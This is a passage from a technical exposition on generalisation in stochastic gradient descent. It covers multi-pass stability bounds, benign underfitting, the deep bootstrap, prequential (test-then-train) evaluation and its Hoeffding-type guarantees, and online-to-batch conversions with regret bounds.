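At a constant learning rate, K passes of n steps each give a bound of 2G²εK, so each pass adds 2G²ε. With G = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.02 per pass. If there is enough weight decay to make the loss curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, the bound no longer grows with the length of training.

Hardt and colleagues then add the error from imperfect minimisation. With the learning rate adjusted to the number of steps, their bound on the excess error is √3 times the classical DG/√n after one pass, and this factor falls towards √2 with more passes. For smooth convex losses, the guarantee for many passes is therefore about as good as the guarantee for one.

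Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a step on the same example can push two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t. The two runs are identical until they reach the replaced example, which in a random order happens halfway through the first pass on average. By then the steps are smaller and amplify the difference less. The bound permits somewhat more than n steps, but not an unlimited number.

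They also trained pairs of networks on image and text data, using training sets that differed by one example within each pair. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap between training and test error, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The distance between the paired networks grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the non-convex bound is pessimistic. It explains less of the networks' behaviour than the convex bound would suggest.

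When the loss is not smooth, its gradient can jump, so two almost identical models may take quite different steps on the same example. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) construct non-smooth convex problems with about 512 parameters per example. After one pass over n examples with a learning rate of about 1/√n, the excess error is of order 1/√n, consistent with the classical guarantee. After a second pass, it can be a constant that does not shrink with n.

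During the first pass, the parameters cannot depend on examples still to come. By the end of it, they can encode the whole training set. The loss in these problems uses that information to steer later steps towards a model that fits the training examples and does badly on new ones. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess error after T steps is of order

1/(εT) + ε√T

For ε = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is √2, which does not depend on n. Smaller steps reduce the excess error, and the best choice, ε = T^(−3/4), makes it of order T^(−1/4). This matches the 1/√n of a single pass only when T = n², or n passes over the data.

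These problems are artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary data behave like them. But they rule out a general theorem that a second pass at the usual learning rate is safe for convex losses.

### Why a poor optimiser can be the better learner

A developer with more data than the computer can process in the time available has little reason to make a second pass. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analyse this case by splitting the excess error, meaning the generalisation error above that of the best possible predictor, into three parts:

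- *Approximation error* is the excess error of the best model in the chosen family. A larger family reduces it.
- *Estimation error* is the further loss from picking the model with the lowest training error instead of the one with the lowest generalisation error. More examples reduce it, and a larger family usually increases it.
- *Optimisation error* is the change in generalisation error from stopping the minimisation early, at a model whose training error is still above the minimum by some tolerance ρ.

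When examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the developer can make ρ tiny, so only the first two parts matter. When time is the limit, reducing ρ leaves less time for new examples. Since training error only approximates generalisation error, minimising it to ten decimal places wastes effort.

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient over all n examples before each step, and the number of steps it needs grows with log(1/ρ). SGD computes one gradient per step and needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, regardless of n. With a million examples, and ignoring constants that depend on the problem, gradient descent needs about 7 million gradients to reach ρ = 0.001, while SGD needs about 1,000. To reach ρ = 10⁻⁹, gradient descent needs about 21 million and SGD a billion, so SGD is a much worse optimiser at high accuracy. But the estimation error for a million examples is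 typically around 1/√n = 0.001, and SGD reaches that accuracy with thousands of times fewer gradients.

In an expanded version, *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet timed the methods on training a linear model to sort 781,265 news documents by topic. A standard program, SVMLight, took 23,642 seconds, or about six and a half hours, and misclassified 6.02% of the test documents. SGD took 1.4 seconds and had the same test error. With a different loss, an advanced optimiser called TRON took 44 seconds to reach a test error of 5.70%, and SGD reached 5.66% in 2.3 seconds. Running TRON for longer minimised the training criterion far more precisely than SGD could, but the test loss had stopped falling long before.

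This analysis still measures SGD by how well it minimises training error, and it assumes a convex problem. But Bottou and Bousquet remark that their estimate of SGD's speed does not include n, the number of training examples, so SGD could reach the desired accuracy on the whole training set without using all of it. They call this a kind of generalisation bound.

### Benign underfitting

If SGD lowers generalisation error directly, it need not lower training error much. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) prove that, for some convex problems, a single pass of SGD over n examples has a generalisation error within order 1/√n of the best possible. Yet its training error and the size of its generalisation gap both stay above a positive constant, however large n is.

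In this construction, each example z is a long list of zeros and ones, in which ones are rare. The model is a vector w, and its loss on z is mainly the length of w after deleting every coordinate where z has a zero. A new example has so few ones that this length is close to zero for any permitted w. But the lists are so long that, by chance, some coordinates have always been one in every example so far. A second part of the loss records these coordinates in extra parameters and makes SGD move w along one of them at each step. Later examples almost certainly have a zero there, so their gradients don't undo the move.

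By the end, w has moved a distance ε along each of about n coordinates. The i-th training example has a one in each of the roughly n − i coordinates that SGD chose after processing it, so the loss on that example is about ε√(n − i). For ε = 1/√n, the average training loss is about two thirds. The loss on a new example is close to zero, and so is the training loss of the model w = 0. SGD has therefore underfitted the training set badly, and the generalisation gap is large and negative.

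Every permitted model has a generalisation error near zero in this problem, so SGD's low error there is unremarkable. The result matters because it shows that the classical one-pass guarantee must come from the use of fresh examples and not from a good fit to the training set. Uniform convergence, stability and most other methods for bounding generalisation error start from the fact that it cannot exceed training error plus the size of the gap between the two. Here the training error and the gap are both large, so the resulting bound is useless, yet the guarantee still holds.

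The first construction needed a number of parameters exponential in n. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced this to order n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it to roughly n. Schliserman and colleagues also proved that in some convex problems with about n² parameters, gradient descent on the full training set comes close to the minimum training error but, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, still has a large excess generalisation error. One pass of SGD with a suitable learning rate is guaranteed to do well on the same problems.

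The effect also depends on how SGD chooses its examples. Koren and colleagues prove that if SGD draws n examples at random with replacement from the training set, a suitable average of its models has both a small gap and a generalisation error of the optimal order.

### Reused images against fresh ones

These theorems concern worst cases. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured what reuse costs in ordinary image classification. They trained each network twice with the same settings and the same number of steps. In the "Real World", it made 100 passes over 50,000 images. In the "Ideal World", it made one pass over 5 million images, so every mini-batch was fresh and SGD descended the generalisation error itself. The comparison splits the error in a new way:

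test error = test error with fresh data + cost of reuse

The last term is called the bootstrap error. Neither term involves the training error. The usual split into training error and generalisation gap is uninformative for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because the training error is zero and the gap equals the test error.

The experiment needed far more images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million similar ones with an image-generating model and labelled them with a 98.5%-accurate classifier. They measured *soft-error*, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. They stopped both runs when the Real World network reached a training error of 1%. After that point the Real World network barely changes, while the Ideal World network can keep improving.

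For 500 randomly chosen network designs, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the test soft-errors in the two worlds were often within 3 percentage points of each other, though the gap between training and test error in the same runs could be large. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, with a fully connected network that can represent everything the convolutional one can. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster in the Ideal World, and each network's test error was nearly the same in both worlds. Nakkiran and colleagues infer that a network generalises well from limited data largely because it learns quickly from unlimited data.

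The result has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. The bootstrap error was larger with small training sets and without *data augmentation*, which means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. It can also be large when the test error rises and falls during training. It was large in a simple linear regression with 20 examples and 1,000 inputs, where the Ideal World model did far better. The result also depends on the measure of error. The test log-loss diverged drastically between the worlds, because long training on the same images makes a network very confident and log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A second test with real photographs of dogs and birds had only 155,000 images, so its Ideal World reused each image up to eight times with different augmentations.

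The evidence is good for image classifiers of that period under standard settings, but it does not explain why reuse does little harm. Later theory partly explains this for simpler models. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, study kernel regression, which approximates the training of very wide neural networks. In their setting, the model first learns the best linear approximation to the true relationship, then the best quadratic one, and so on. With d inputs, the model needs about d² examples to learn the quadratic part and about d³ to learn the cubic part. With 100 inputs and 50,000 examples, it would therefore learn the quadratic part but not the cubic.

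Until it reaches that limit, it performs almost as well as a model trained on unlimited data, even after its training error has fallen to zero. After that, the model with unlimited data performs better. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a kernel with a built-in symmetry that takes longer to fit its training set but generalises better, so fast training is not necessary for good generalisation.

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) analyses how many passes over the training data are worth making for linear models whose inputs range from strongly to very weakly varying. A single pass leaves much of the weak inputs' effect unlearned, and further passes recover some of it. The excess error depends on how quickly the variation falls from one input to the next (exponent a) and how quickly the inputs' contribution to the answer falls (exponent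 b). If a is greater than b and the model is large enough, reusing n examples works as well as using fresh ones for up to about n^(a/b − 1) passes. If a = 2 and b = 1.5, a million examples support about 100 passes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error is then about 0.01, compared with 0.03 for a single pass.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, define the *effective reuse rate* as the factor by which a data set would have to grow for one pass to match K passes over the original. For linear regression in which every input varies by at least some minimum amount, the rate is close to K as long as K is much smaller than log n, then levels off at a value proportional to log n. This limit arises because one pass at a constant learning rate leaves an excess error of order log n / n, while many passes reach order 1/n. If the learning rate falls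 during training, one pass can reach order 1/n, and reuse can reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

When the variation of the inputs follows a power law, the limit on the reuse rate grows faster, as a power of n. In language-model runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, Yan and colleagues found that the number of useful passes rose in proportion to log n. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier, in 2023, fitted a formula to language models in which the value of K passes did not depend on the size of the data set.

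## Why does the error on each new example estimate generalisation error?

As the last section showed, a fresh example gives SGD an unbiased estimate of the slope of the generalisation error. If the computer records the loss on the same example before updating the model, that loss is an unbiased estimate of the generalisation error itself.

### Test first, then train

Write θₜ₋₁ for the parameters after training on the first t − 1 examples. Step t then goes as follows:

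1. The learner receives the input of a new example zₜ.
2. The current model, with parameters θₜ₋₁, makes a prediction.
3. The correct answer arrives, and the computer records the loss ℓₜ = L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁).
4. The learner trains on zₜ, which changes the parameters to θₜ.

The online error at step t is the loss ℓₜ, and the running average after n steps is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n. The true value may arrive late. For example, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, describe a sensor network whose model predicts a measurement k time steps ahead, so the computer can calculate the loss only after k steps.

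Any learning method can follow this protocol. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005) note in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* that a method designed for a fixed data set can retrain on everything seen so far whenever an example arrives. That takes n training runs for n examples, so they suggest updating the model less often, for example once every 0.1n examples. SGD doesn't need this shortcut, because it already computes the prediction on each example to find the gradient. With mini-batches, SGD computes the predictions for the whole batch before the update.

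The protocol has several names because different fields took it up for different purposes. The statistician Philip Dawid set out the *prequential* approach in 1984, in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains that the word combines "predictive" and "sequential", and that the approach treats data as a sequence of observations arriving one after another. Its purpose is to judge a forecasting method by comparing each forecast with what happened next.

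Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, introduced *progressive validation* as a way to train on held-out examples after testing on them. Researchers who work with data streams, where examples keep arriving and cannot all be stored, call this *test-then-train*. The *EvaluatePrequential* tool in scikit-multiflow, a software library for such streams, uses "prequential" and "interleaved test-then-train" for the same method. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) uses the term "rolling validation".

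### Why a single online error is unbiased

Suppose the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, in which p(z) is the probability of drawing z. The past consists of z₁, …, zₜ₋₁ and any random choices made in training, such as the initial parameters.

Once the past is known, θₜ₋₁ is a fixed list of numbers. The next example is independent of the past, so knowing the past does not change the probabilities p(z). The expected online error, given the past, is therefore

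E[ℓₜ | past] = Σ p(z) · L(z, θₜ₋₁) = C(θₜ₋₁)

The sum is the definition of generalisation error, so this completes the proof.

In the second section, the average loss was an unbiased estimate of generalisation error for a model fixed before any of the data was seen. Here, each loss is unbiased as long as the learner fixed the model before seeing the one example that tests it, so the model may depend in any way on the earlier examples.

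The number-guessing problem shows the result at work. At step t the prediction m is the mean of t − 1 earlier numbers. Given those numbers, the expected online error is 1 + (m − μ)², the generalisation error of that particular model. Averaging over all possible pasts replaces (m − μ)² with its expected value, and the expected online error at step t becomes

1 + 1/(t − 1)

This is 2 at step 2, when the learner has seen one number, and 1.1 at step 11, the same as the expected generalisation error found earlier for ten numbers. At step 1 there are no earlier numbers to average, so the learner has to start with an arbitrary guess or skip the test.

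### Averaging errors that are not independent

A single online error is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the model's generalisation error. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is always 0 or 1, even if the model errs on 8% of new examples. A useful estimate needs many online errors, but each comes from a different model.

Write Dₜ = ℓₜ − C(θₜ₋₁) for the noise in the online error at step t. Adding up n steps gives

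(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n = (C(θ₀) + … + C(θₙ₋₁))/n + (D₁ + … + Dₙ)/n

The left side is the running average, which is known. The first term on the right is the quantity it estimates, the average generalisation error of the successive models, which can differ from the generalisation error of the latest model. The last term is the average noise.

The proof above shows that E[Dₜ | past] = 0 at every step. Terms with this property are called *martingale differences*. The standard example is a gambler who bets on a fair coin and can choose each stake based on all the earlier tosses. Whatever the stake, the expected gain on the next toss is zero.

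The noise terms are not independent, because a wrong prediction leads the learner to change the model, which alters the probability of a mistake on the next example. *OEUVRE* notes that online errors in general are not i.i.d., even when the examples are. However, the usual formula for the variance of an average requires only uncorrelated terms.

To see that they are, square the sum D₁ + … + Dₙ. The result contains the squares Dₜ² and the cross terms 2DᵢDₜ, with i earlier than t. By step t, Dᵢ is a known number, so it can come outside the expected value:

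E[DᵢDₜ | past] = Dᵢ · E[Dₜ | past] = Dᵢ · 0 = 0

Every cross term is therefore zero on average, and only the squares remain:

E[(average noise)²] = (E[D₁²] + … + E[Dₙ²]) / n²

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives a compact version of the proof, in which the variance of Dₜ given the past is C(θₜ₋₁) · (1 − C(θₜ₋₁)) for the 0-or-1 loss. This is at most 1/4, so the average noise over n examples has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 examples. If every model errs on about 8% of new examples, the standard deviation for 10,000 examples is about 0.0027.

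The argument relies on information flowing only from earlier examples to later models. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a data set and tests on the rest, lacks this property. Dawid points out in *Prequential Analysis* that with this method, two examples can each help predict the other.

Blum and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they credit to Michael Kearns and Dana Ron. A learner counts the positive examples it has seen and predicts "positive" if the count is even and "negative" if it is odd. The labels are fair coin tosses, so every model errs on half of new examples. Suppose the learner is tested by leaving out each example in turn and training on the others. If the whole data set has an even number of positives, leaving out a positive makes the count odd and the prediction "negative", while leaving out a negative keeps the count even and the prediction "positive",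 so every prediction is wrong. If the total is odd, every prediction is right. The estimated error is therefore either 100% or 0%, however much data there is. Under test-then-train, each label is a new coin toss, independent of the earlier examples, so the running average of the errors settles at 50%.

### A guarantee as good as a held-out set's

The variance gives the typical size of the noise. For a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, Blum and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's inequality applies to progressive validation just as it does to a held-out set. In their set-up there is an ordinary training set and a test set of m examples. Model i trains on the training set and the first i − 1 test examples, and then predicts test example i. Their Theorem 4 says that for any α > 0, the probability that the average online error exceeds the average generalisation error of the m models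 by more than α is at most

e^(−2mα²)

and the same limit holds for falling short by more than α. Starting with an empty training set gives the ordinary test-then-train protocol, with m = n.

The proof of the usual inequality for independent draws needs one change:

1. Choose a number c > 0. The noise terms add up to more than nα exactly when e^(c(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) is greater than e^(cnα). A positive random quantity exceeds a given level with a probability of at most its expected value divided by that level, so it is enough to bound the expected value of e^(c(D₁ + … + Dₙ)).
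2. Given the past, Dₜ has an expected value of zero and lies in an interval of length 1, because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and C(θₜ₋₁) is fixed. A standard lemma by Hoeffding then gives E[e^(cDₜ) | past] ≤ e^(c²/8), whatever the model.
3. For independent terms, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Here the terms are dependent, so take them off one at a time from the end. Given the past at step n, all the earlier factors are known, and the last one contributes at most e^(c²/8). Repeating this for steps n − 1, n − 2 and so on gives a total of at most e^(nc²/8).
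4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nc²/8 − cnα). The best choice, c = 4α, makes this e^(−2nα²).

Only step 3 changes, and it uses the same fact that made the cross terms vanish. Blum and colleagues credit Nick Littlestone with a detailed proof of a related version that bounds the noise relative to the size of the error.

Allowing for deviations in both directions, the running average lies within √(ln(2/η)/2n) of the average generalisation error with probability at least 1 − η. The first section gave the same formula for a model tested on n held-out examples, so 10,000 online errors again give a distance of 0.014 with 95% probability. Gama and colleagues calculate that 18,444 examples are enough to reduce the distance to 0.01. They use the inequality for independent draws, and online errors are not independent, but the same number follows from Theorem 4.

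The formula doesn't depend on the number of models or parameters. If a network of any size makes a single pass over 50,000 independent images, its average online error lies within 0.006 of the average generalisation error of its successive models, with 95% probability. The bound over all possible Inception networks in the second section was about 19 for the same number of images. That bound has to allow for the learner picking whichever network fits the test examples best, whereas under test-then-train the learner has to choose each model before it sees the example that tests it.

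In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001), Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile proved a similar bound for any loss with a limited range. Their bound is about twice as wide because they use only the fact that each noise term lies between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2. But it also applies unchanged to regression, where the loss may be a squared distance, as long as that distance has a known maximum.

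### Is the reuse of test examples free?

Theorem 4 gives the same worst-case limit for progressive validation as for a held-out set, but the two methods may still differ in practice. Blum and colleagues compare them directly in Theorem 5. They define the progressive hypothesis, which picks one of the m successive models at random for every prediction, so its generalisation error equals the average over those models. They prove that estimating this error from the online errors already recorded gives an expected squared distance from the true error no larger than testing the progressive hypothesis on m new held-out examples.

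The proof compares two variances under the 0-or-1 loss. Let eᵢ be the generalisation error of model i, and ē the average of the eᵢ over the m models. The progressive hypothesis errs on a new held-out example with probability ē, so the variance of its average error on m such examples is ē(1 − ē)/m. For the online errors, the cross terms vanish and the variance is the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), divided by m. This variance is no larger than the first, because the average of the eᵢ² is at least ē². The difference is the variance of the eᵢ across the models, divided by m.

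Suppose there are 100 test examples, and the first 50 models err on 50% of new examples while the last 50 err on 10%. The progressive hypothesis then errs on 30%. An estimate of this error from 100 new held-out examples has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the estimate from the online errors. The held-out estimate is noisier because the number of examples that go to the worse models varies by chance, whereas online evaluation tests each model exactly once.

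The result is limited to the average squared distance. Blum and colleagues say that the argument fails for higher powers, which give more weight to rare, large mistakes. The result is also about the progressive hypothesis, which picks one of the earlier models at random, and few people would want to deploy such a model. The practical gain is that the models have, on average, trained on about half of the test examples as well as on the training set. John Langford says on his page of *prediction bounds* that progressive validation on m examples gives a bound about as tight as a held-out set of size m.

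Kääriäinen and Langford later made the guarantee tighter by asking how badly the running average could possibly mislead. They imagine an opponent who controls both the learner and the data distribution. Before each example, the opponent looks at the record of mistakes so far and chooses the probability p of an error on the next one. The aim is to make the expected number of errors exceed the observed number by at least x. If gₙ(x) is the highest probability of success over n examples, then

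gₙ(x) = max over p of [ p · gₙ₋₁(x + 1 − p) + (1 − p) · gₙ₋₁(x − p) ]

An error has probability p and sets the opponent back by 1 − p, while a correct prediction moves the opponent forward by p. With no examples left, the opponent has succeeded if x, the gain still needed, is zero or less. With one example left and x between 0 and 1, the opponent's best choice is p = x. This succeeds if no error occurs, so the probability of success is g₁(x) = 1 − x. For longer runs, a computer has to work through the recurrence.

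A refined version also uses the observed number of mistakes. Its bounds are somewhat wider than the exact ones for a held-out set and much narrower than the earlier bounds for online errors. So training on the test examples slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee, at least for the best bounds calculated at the time.

### What happens if the score comes after the update

The order of steps 3 and 4 is essential. If the learner trains on zₜ first, it records the loss L(zₜ, θₜ). The parameters θₜ depend on zₜ, so the sum in the proof no longer describes a fixed model evaluated on every possible example.

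If we score a lookup table on each example after updating it on that example, its error is always zero, because it has just stored the answer. The table of sums in the first section would also have zero error if scored this way, although its generalisation error is about 69%.

The bias is smaller for models that change only a little with each example, but it does not average out. In the number-guessing problem, the update moves the mean towards xₜ by a fraction 1/t of the distance, so the remaining distance is 1 − 1/t times what it was. The expected loss after the update is

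(1 − 1/t)² · (1 + 1/(t − 1)) = 1 − 1/t

This is exactly the expected training error for t numbers. At step 11 the expected loss is 1.1 if the example is scored before the update and 0.91 if it is scored after. For SGD with a small learning rate ε, updating on an example lowers the loss on that example by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient. Badly predicted examples tend to have long gradients, so scoring after the update understates their loss the most.

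### What the other assumptions do

*Independence* lets the proof use the same probabilities p(z) whatever examples came before. If every number in the number-guessing problem arrived twice in a row, a learner that repeated the last number would have zero error on every second example, even though its expected generalisation error is 2.

Reusing a training set also breaks the independence between the model and the examples, even if the learner records each loss before updating the model. When the learner draws at random from examples it has already used, that loss is an unbiased estimate of the current model's training error, not its generalisation error. This matches the last section's result that SGD on reused examples follows the slope of the training error.

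*Stationarity* means that each new example comes from the same distribution used to define C(θ). If the distribution changes but the examples remain independent, each online error still estimates the current model's error on the current distribution, but the running average mixes errors from different distributions.

The proof makes no assumption about the learner, so the model need not improve or converge, and the loss need not be convex. Gama and colleagues prove that the running average converges to the lowest error any model could achieve, but only for learners that converge to that error. For other learners, the average still tracks the errors of the successive models.

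Because the model may depend on the past in any way, a developer can watch the running average and adjust the learning rate halfway through a run without biasing the later online errors. However, using the results to choose which average to report can bias the estimate. Suppose a model errs half the time and never learns. A developer who stops after one prediction if it is right, and otherwise makes a second and reports the average of the two, will report an error of 37.5% on average. The lowest running average out of twenty separate runs also tends to be too low, because choosing the lowest favours lucky runs. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general rule that whether an estimate is unbiased depends on how people use the data, whatever they call the data set.

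## Which model does a running average of online errors describe?

As the last section showed, the running average of n online errors estimates the average generalisation error of the n models that made the predictions, θ₀ to θₙ₋₁. A developer who stops after n examples will usually deploy θₙ. That model made none of the predictions, and most of the models that made them had trained on far less data.

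### Why the full average is usually pessimistic

In the number-guessing problem, a learner that has seen ten numbers has made nine predictions, because it had nothing to average before the first number arrived. Its first prediction was the mean of one number and had an expected squared error of 2. The second had an expected error of 1.5, and the ninth 1.11. The nine expected errors average 1.31, but the final model, the mean of all ten numbers, has an expected generalisation error of 1.1. No prediction can have an expected error below 1, so the avoidable part of the final model's error is 0.10, whereas using the average instead would give 0.31. The first prediction accounts for more than a third of that 0.31.

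The size of this effect depends on how fast the learner improves. In the number-guessing problem, the average error over n numbers is about (ln n + 0.6)/n above the minimum, while the final model's error is 1/n above it. For n = 10,000, the average's excess error is about ten times the final model's, but the two differ by less than 0.001. The gap matters for longer when learning is slower. If the excess error falls in proportion to 1/√t, as in the worst-case guarantee for SGD, the average excess over the first n models is about twice that of the latest one, however large n is.

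Gama and colleagues call the full average a pessimistic estimator for this reason. They prove that, for learners that approach the lowest possible error, the full average is at least as high as the average over a recent stretch, provided the stretch is long enough but short compared with the whole history. If a learner gets worse, the full average can be too optimistic instead. Suppose a model errs on 10% of examples for 9,000 steps, and then a badly chosen learning rate raises its error to 50% for the next 1,000. The full average is 14%, far below the current model's 50%.

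If the learner updates after every example, each model makes only one prediction, so the developer cannot average the latest model's losses alone. Benczúr, Kocsis and Pálovics (2018), in *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams*, note that a model in a stream may make too few predictions to evaluate by the usual methods. The developer can either deploy a model that the running average describes or change the average so that it describes the latest model.

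### Deploying a model that the average describes

*Online-to-batch conversion* takes the first approach, building a single model from the sequence that an online learner produces. "Batch" means the ordinary setting, where all the data are available at the start. Dekel and Singer explain in *Data-Driven Online to Batch Conversions* that conversion is appealing because online algorithms are typically fast, simple and memory-efficient, while many learning problems arise in batch form.

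The simplest conversion picks one of the models θ₀ to θₙ₋₁ at random. Its expected generalisation error over the random pick is exactly the average that the online errors estimate, so every bound in the last section applies to it. The progressive hypothesis of Blum and colleagues also picks at random, but makes a new pick for every prediction. A single pick needs less storage, because the developer can choose the step in advance and save only that model. However, it may select an early model. In the number-guessing example, it has a one-in-nine chance of selecting the model with an expected error of 2.

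Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, proposed choosing the model deliberately. His method runs the online algorithm, collects the models it used for its predictions, and picks the one that does best in a later test on separate data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed how to do without the extra data. Model θₜ has not trained on any example after the t-th, so those n − t examples can test it. A late model has very few of them and may do well by luck, so their method adds a penalty of roughly √(ln n/(n − t)) to each model's average loss on its later examples and picks the model with the lowest total.

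With high probability, the chosen model's generalisation error exceeds the running average by at most an amount of order √(ln n/n), because the lowest generalisation error in a sequence of models cannot be higher than their average. The procedure applies to any bounded loss, including the 0-or-1 loss, but for 10,000 examples it requires storing 10,000 models and making about 50 million predictions. A later procedure by Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile has a margin that depends on the running average itself. If that average is close to zero, the margin shrinks to order (ln n)²/n.

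For convex losses, the developer can average the models instead of choosing between them. *Jensen's inequality* says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the generalisation error C, and the mean θ̄ of the n models satisfies

C(θ̄) ≤ (C(θ₀) + … + C(θₙ₋₁))/n

The running average is then, up to noise, an upper bound on the generalisation error of θ̄. To compute θ̄, the computer needs to store only a running mean of the parameters.

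In the number-guessing example, the mean of the nine models that made predictions has an expected generalisation error of 1.19, which is below the running average of 1.31, as Jensen's inequality requires. It is still above the final model's 1.1 because averaging the models gives too much weight to the early numbers. The first number gets 31% of the weight, the ninth 1% and the tenth none, while the final model gives each of the ten numbers 10%.

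Neural networks have losses that are not convex in the parameters, so the inequality above fails for them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, however, prove their theorem for the average of the models' *predictions*, and it requires the loss to be convex only in the prediction. The squared loss meets this condition, as does the log-loss as a function of the predicted probability. If the loss is bounded, the theorem therefore covers a network whose developer keeps all n versions and averages their outputs, which is rarely practical. For linear models, averaging the predictions gives the same result as averaging the parameters.

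### From regret to generalisation error

These conversions are useful to theorists because the running average has a convenient decomposition. *Regret*, written R, is the learner's total online loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

R = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − min over θ of [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The best single model in hindsight is the one with the lowest training error on the n examples. Dividing by n therefore gives

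running average = lowest training error + R/n

The second section showed that the lowest training error is, on average, no higher than the generalisation error of the best model, C(θ*). And the expected running average equals the expected average of C over the models that made the predictions. So the randomly picked model, and the averaged model if the loss is convex, has an expected generalisation error of at most

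C(θ*) + E[R]/n

In the number-guessing example, the nine online errors have an expected total of 11.83. The best single prediction for those nine numbers, their mean, has an expected total loss of 8. The expected regret is therefore 3.83, or 0.43 per prediction. The bound is 1.43, compared with a true average online error of 1.31.

A regret bound need not assume anything about where the data come from. Theorists usually prove such bounds for every possible sequence of examples, including one that an opponent picks to make the learner fail. In the 2004 journal version of their paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say the distinctive feature of their approach is that its main tools make no probabilistic assumptions, so the step to generalisation error needs only elementary statistics. The analysis assumes independence and stationarity only at that step.

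SGD on convex losses is the standard example. If we apply the squared-distance argument from the third section to the loss on each example instead of to C, we find that the regret is at most DG√n for any sequence. Dividing by n gives DG/√n, the classical one-pass guarantee.

Some losses allow much lower regret. In *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026) study a learner that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer from d inputs and is compared with all linear models whose weight vector has length at most B. The learner averages the predictions of many weight vectors, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and this keeps its regret to order d·log(Bn). For a million examples, ignoring constants, a regret of log n is about 0.00001 per example, compared with 0.001 for a regret of √n. However, the algorithm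 needs on the order of B³n⁵ operations in the worst case, which is far fewer than the B¹⁸n³⁷ of an earlier method but still too many for a million examples. Plain online gradient descent has a regret of order B√n, but its number of operations is proportional to n.

Online-to-batch conversion also transfers results to new problems. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that watches a person choose among options and tries to infer what that person is maximising. The learner's regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, plus a term for how far the choices fall short of the best available. The paper then uses conversion to get a guarantee for a fixed data set.

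In the usual conversion, SGD computes each gradient at its current model and averages the models separately. A newer variant, Ashok Cutkosky's "stabilised" conversion, computes each gradient at the average of the models so far. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) builds on this version. With a bounded set of parameters and equal weights, the average moves by only about 1/t at step t. For smooth convex functions with exact gradients, conversions of this family reach an error of order 1/T² after T steps, which nobody has shown for the usual conversion. When each gradient comes from a fresh example, the loss recorded at each step is that of the averaged model. The online errors then follow the model that the developer intends to deploy, although the average of all these errors still includes those of its early versions.

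None of these guarantees covers the last model, θₙ. Regret is a total, so one bad model hardly affects it, and no online error is measured after the final update, so the errors won't show whether that update ruined the model. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues leave the last model out of their average. If the expected generalisation error never rises from one step to the next, as in the number-guessing problem, then the last model is at least as good as the average one in expectation, and the running average does not underestimate its error in expectation.

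Without that assumption, a guarantee for the last model requires analysing the particular algorithm. Ohad Shamir and Tong Zhang proved in 2013 that, for SGD on convex losses with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the last model's expected excess error is at most of order log n/√n. The corresponding bound for a suitable average of the models is of order 1/√n. Nicholas Harvey and colleagues later proved that the extra factor of log n is unavoidable in the worst case with that learning rate.

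### Averaging only the recent errors

The other option is to keep the latest model and discount the old errors. A *sliding window* takes the mean of the last w online errors. A longer window makes this mean less noisy because it averages more errors, but it also includes more errors from out-of-date models, so it describes the current model less closely.

Suppose the generalisation error, measured with the 0-or-1 loss, is 0.10 + 0.5/√t at step t, so it is 0.105 at step 10,000. The table shows how well different averages would estimate this value. Bias is the expected estimate minus 0.105, noise is the standard deviation of the estimate, and the last column is the square root of the sum of their squares.

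| Online errors averaged | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
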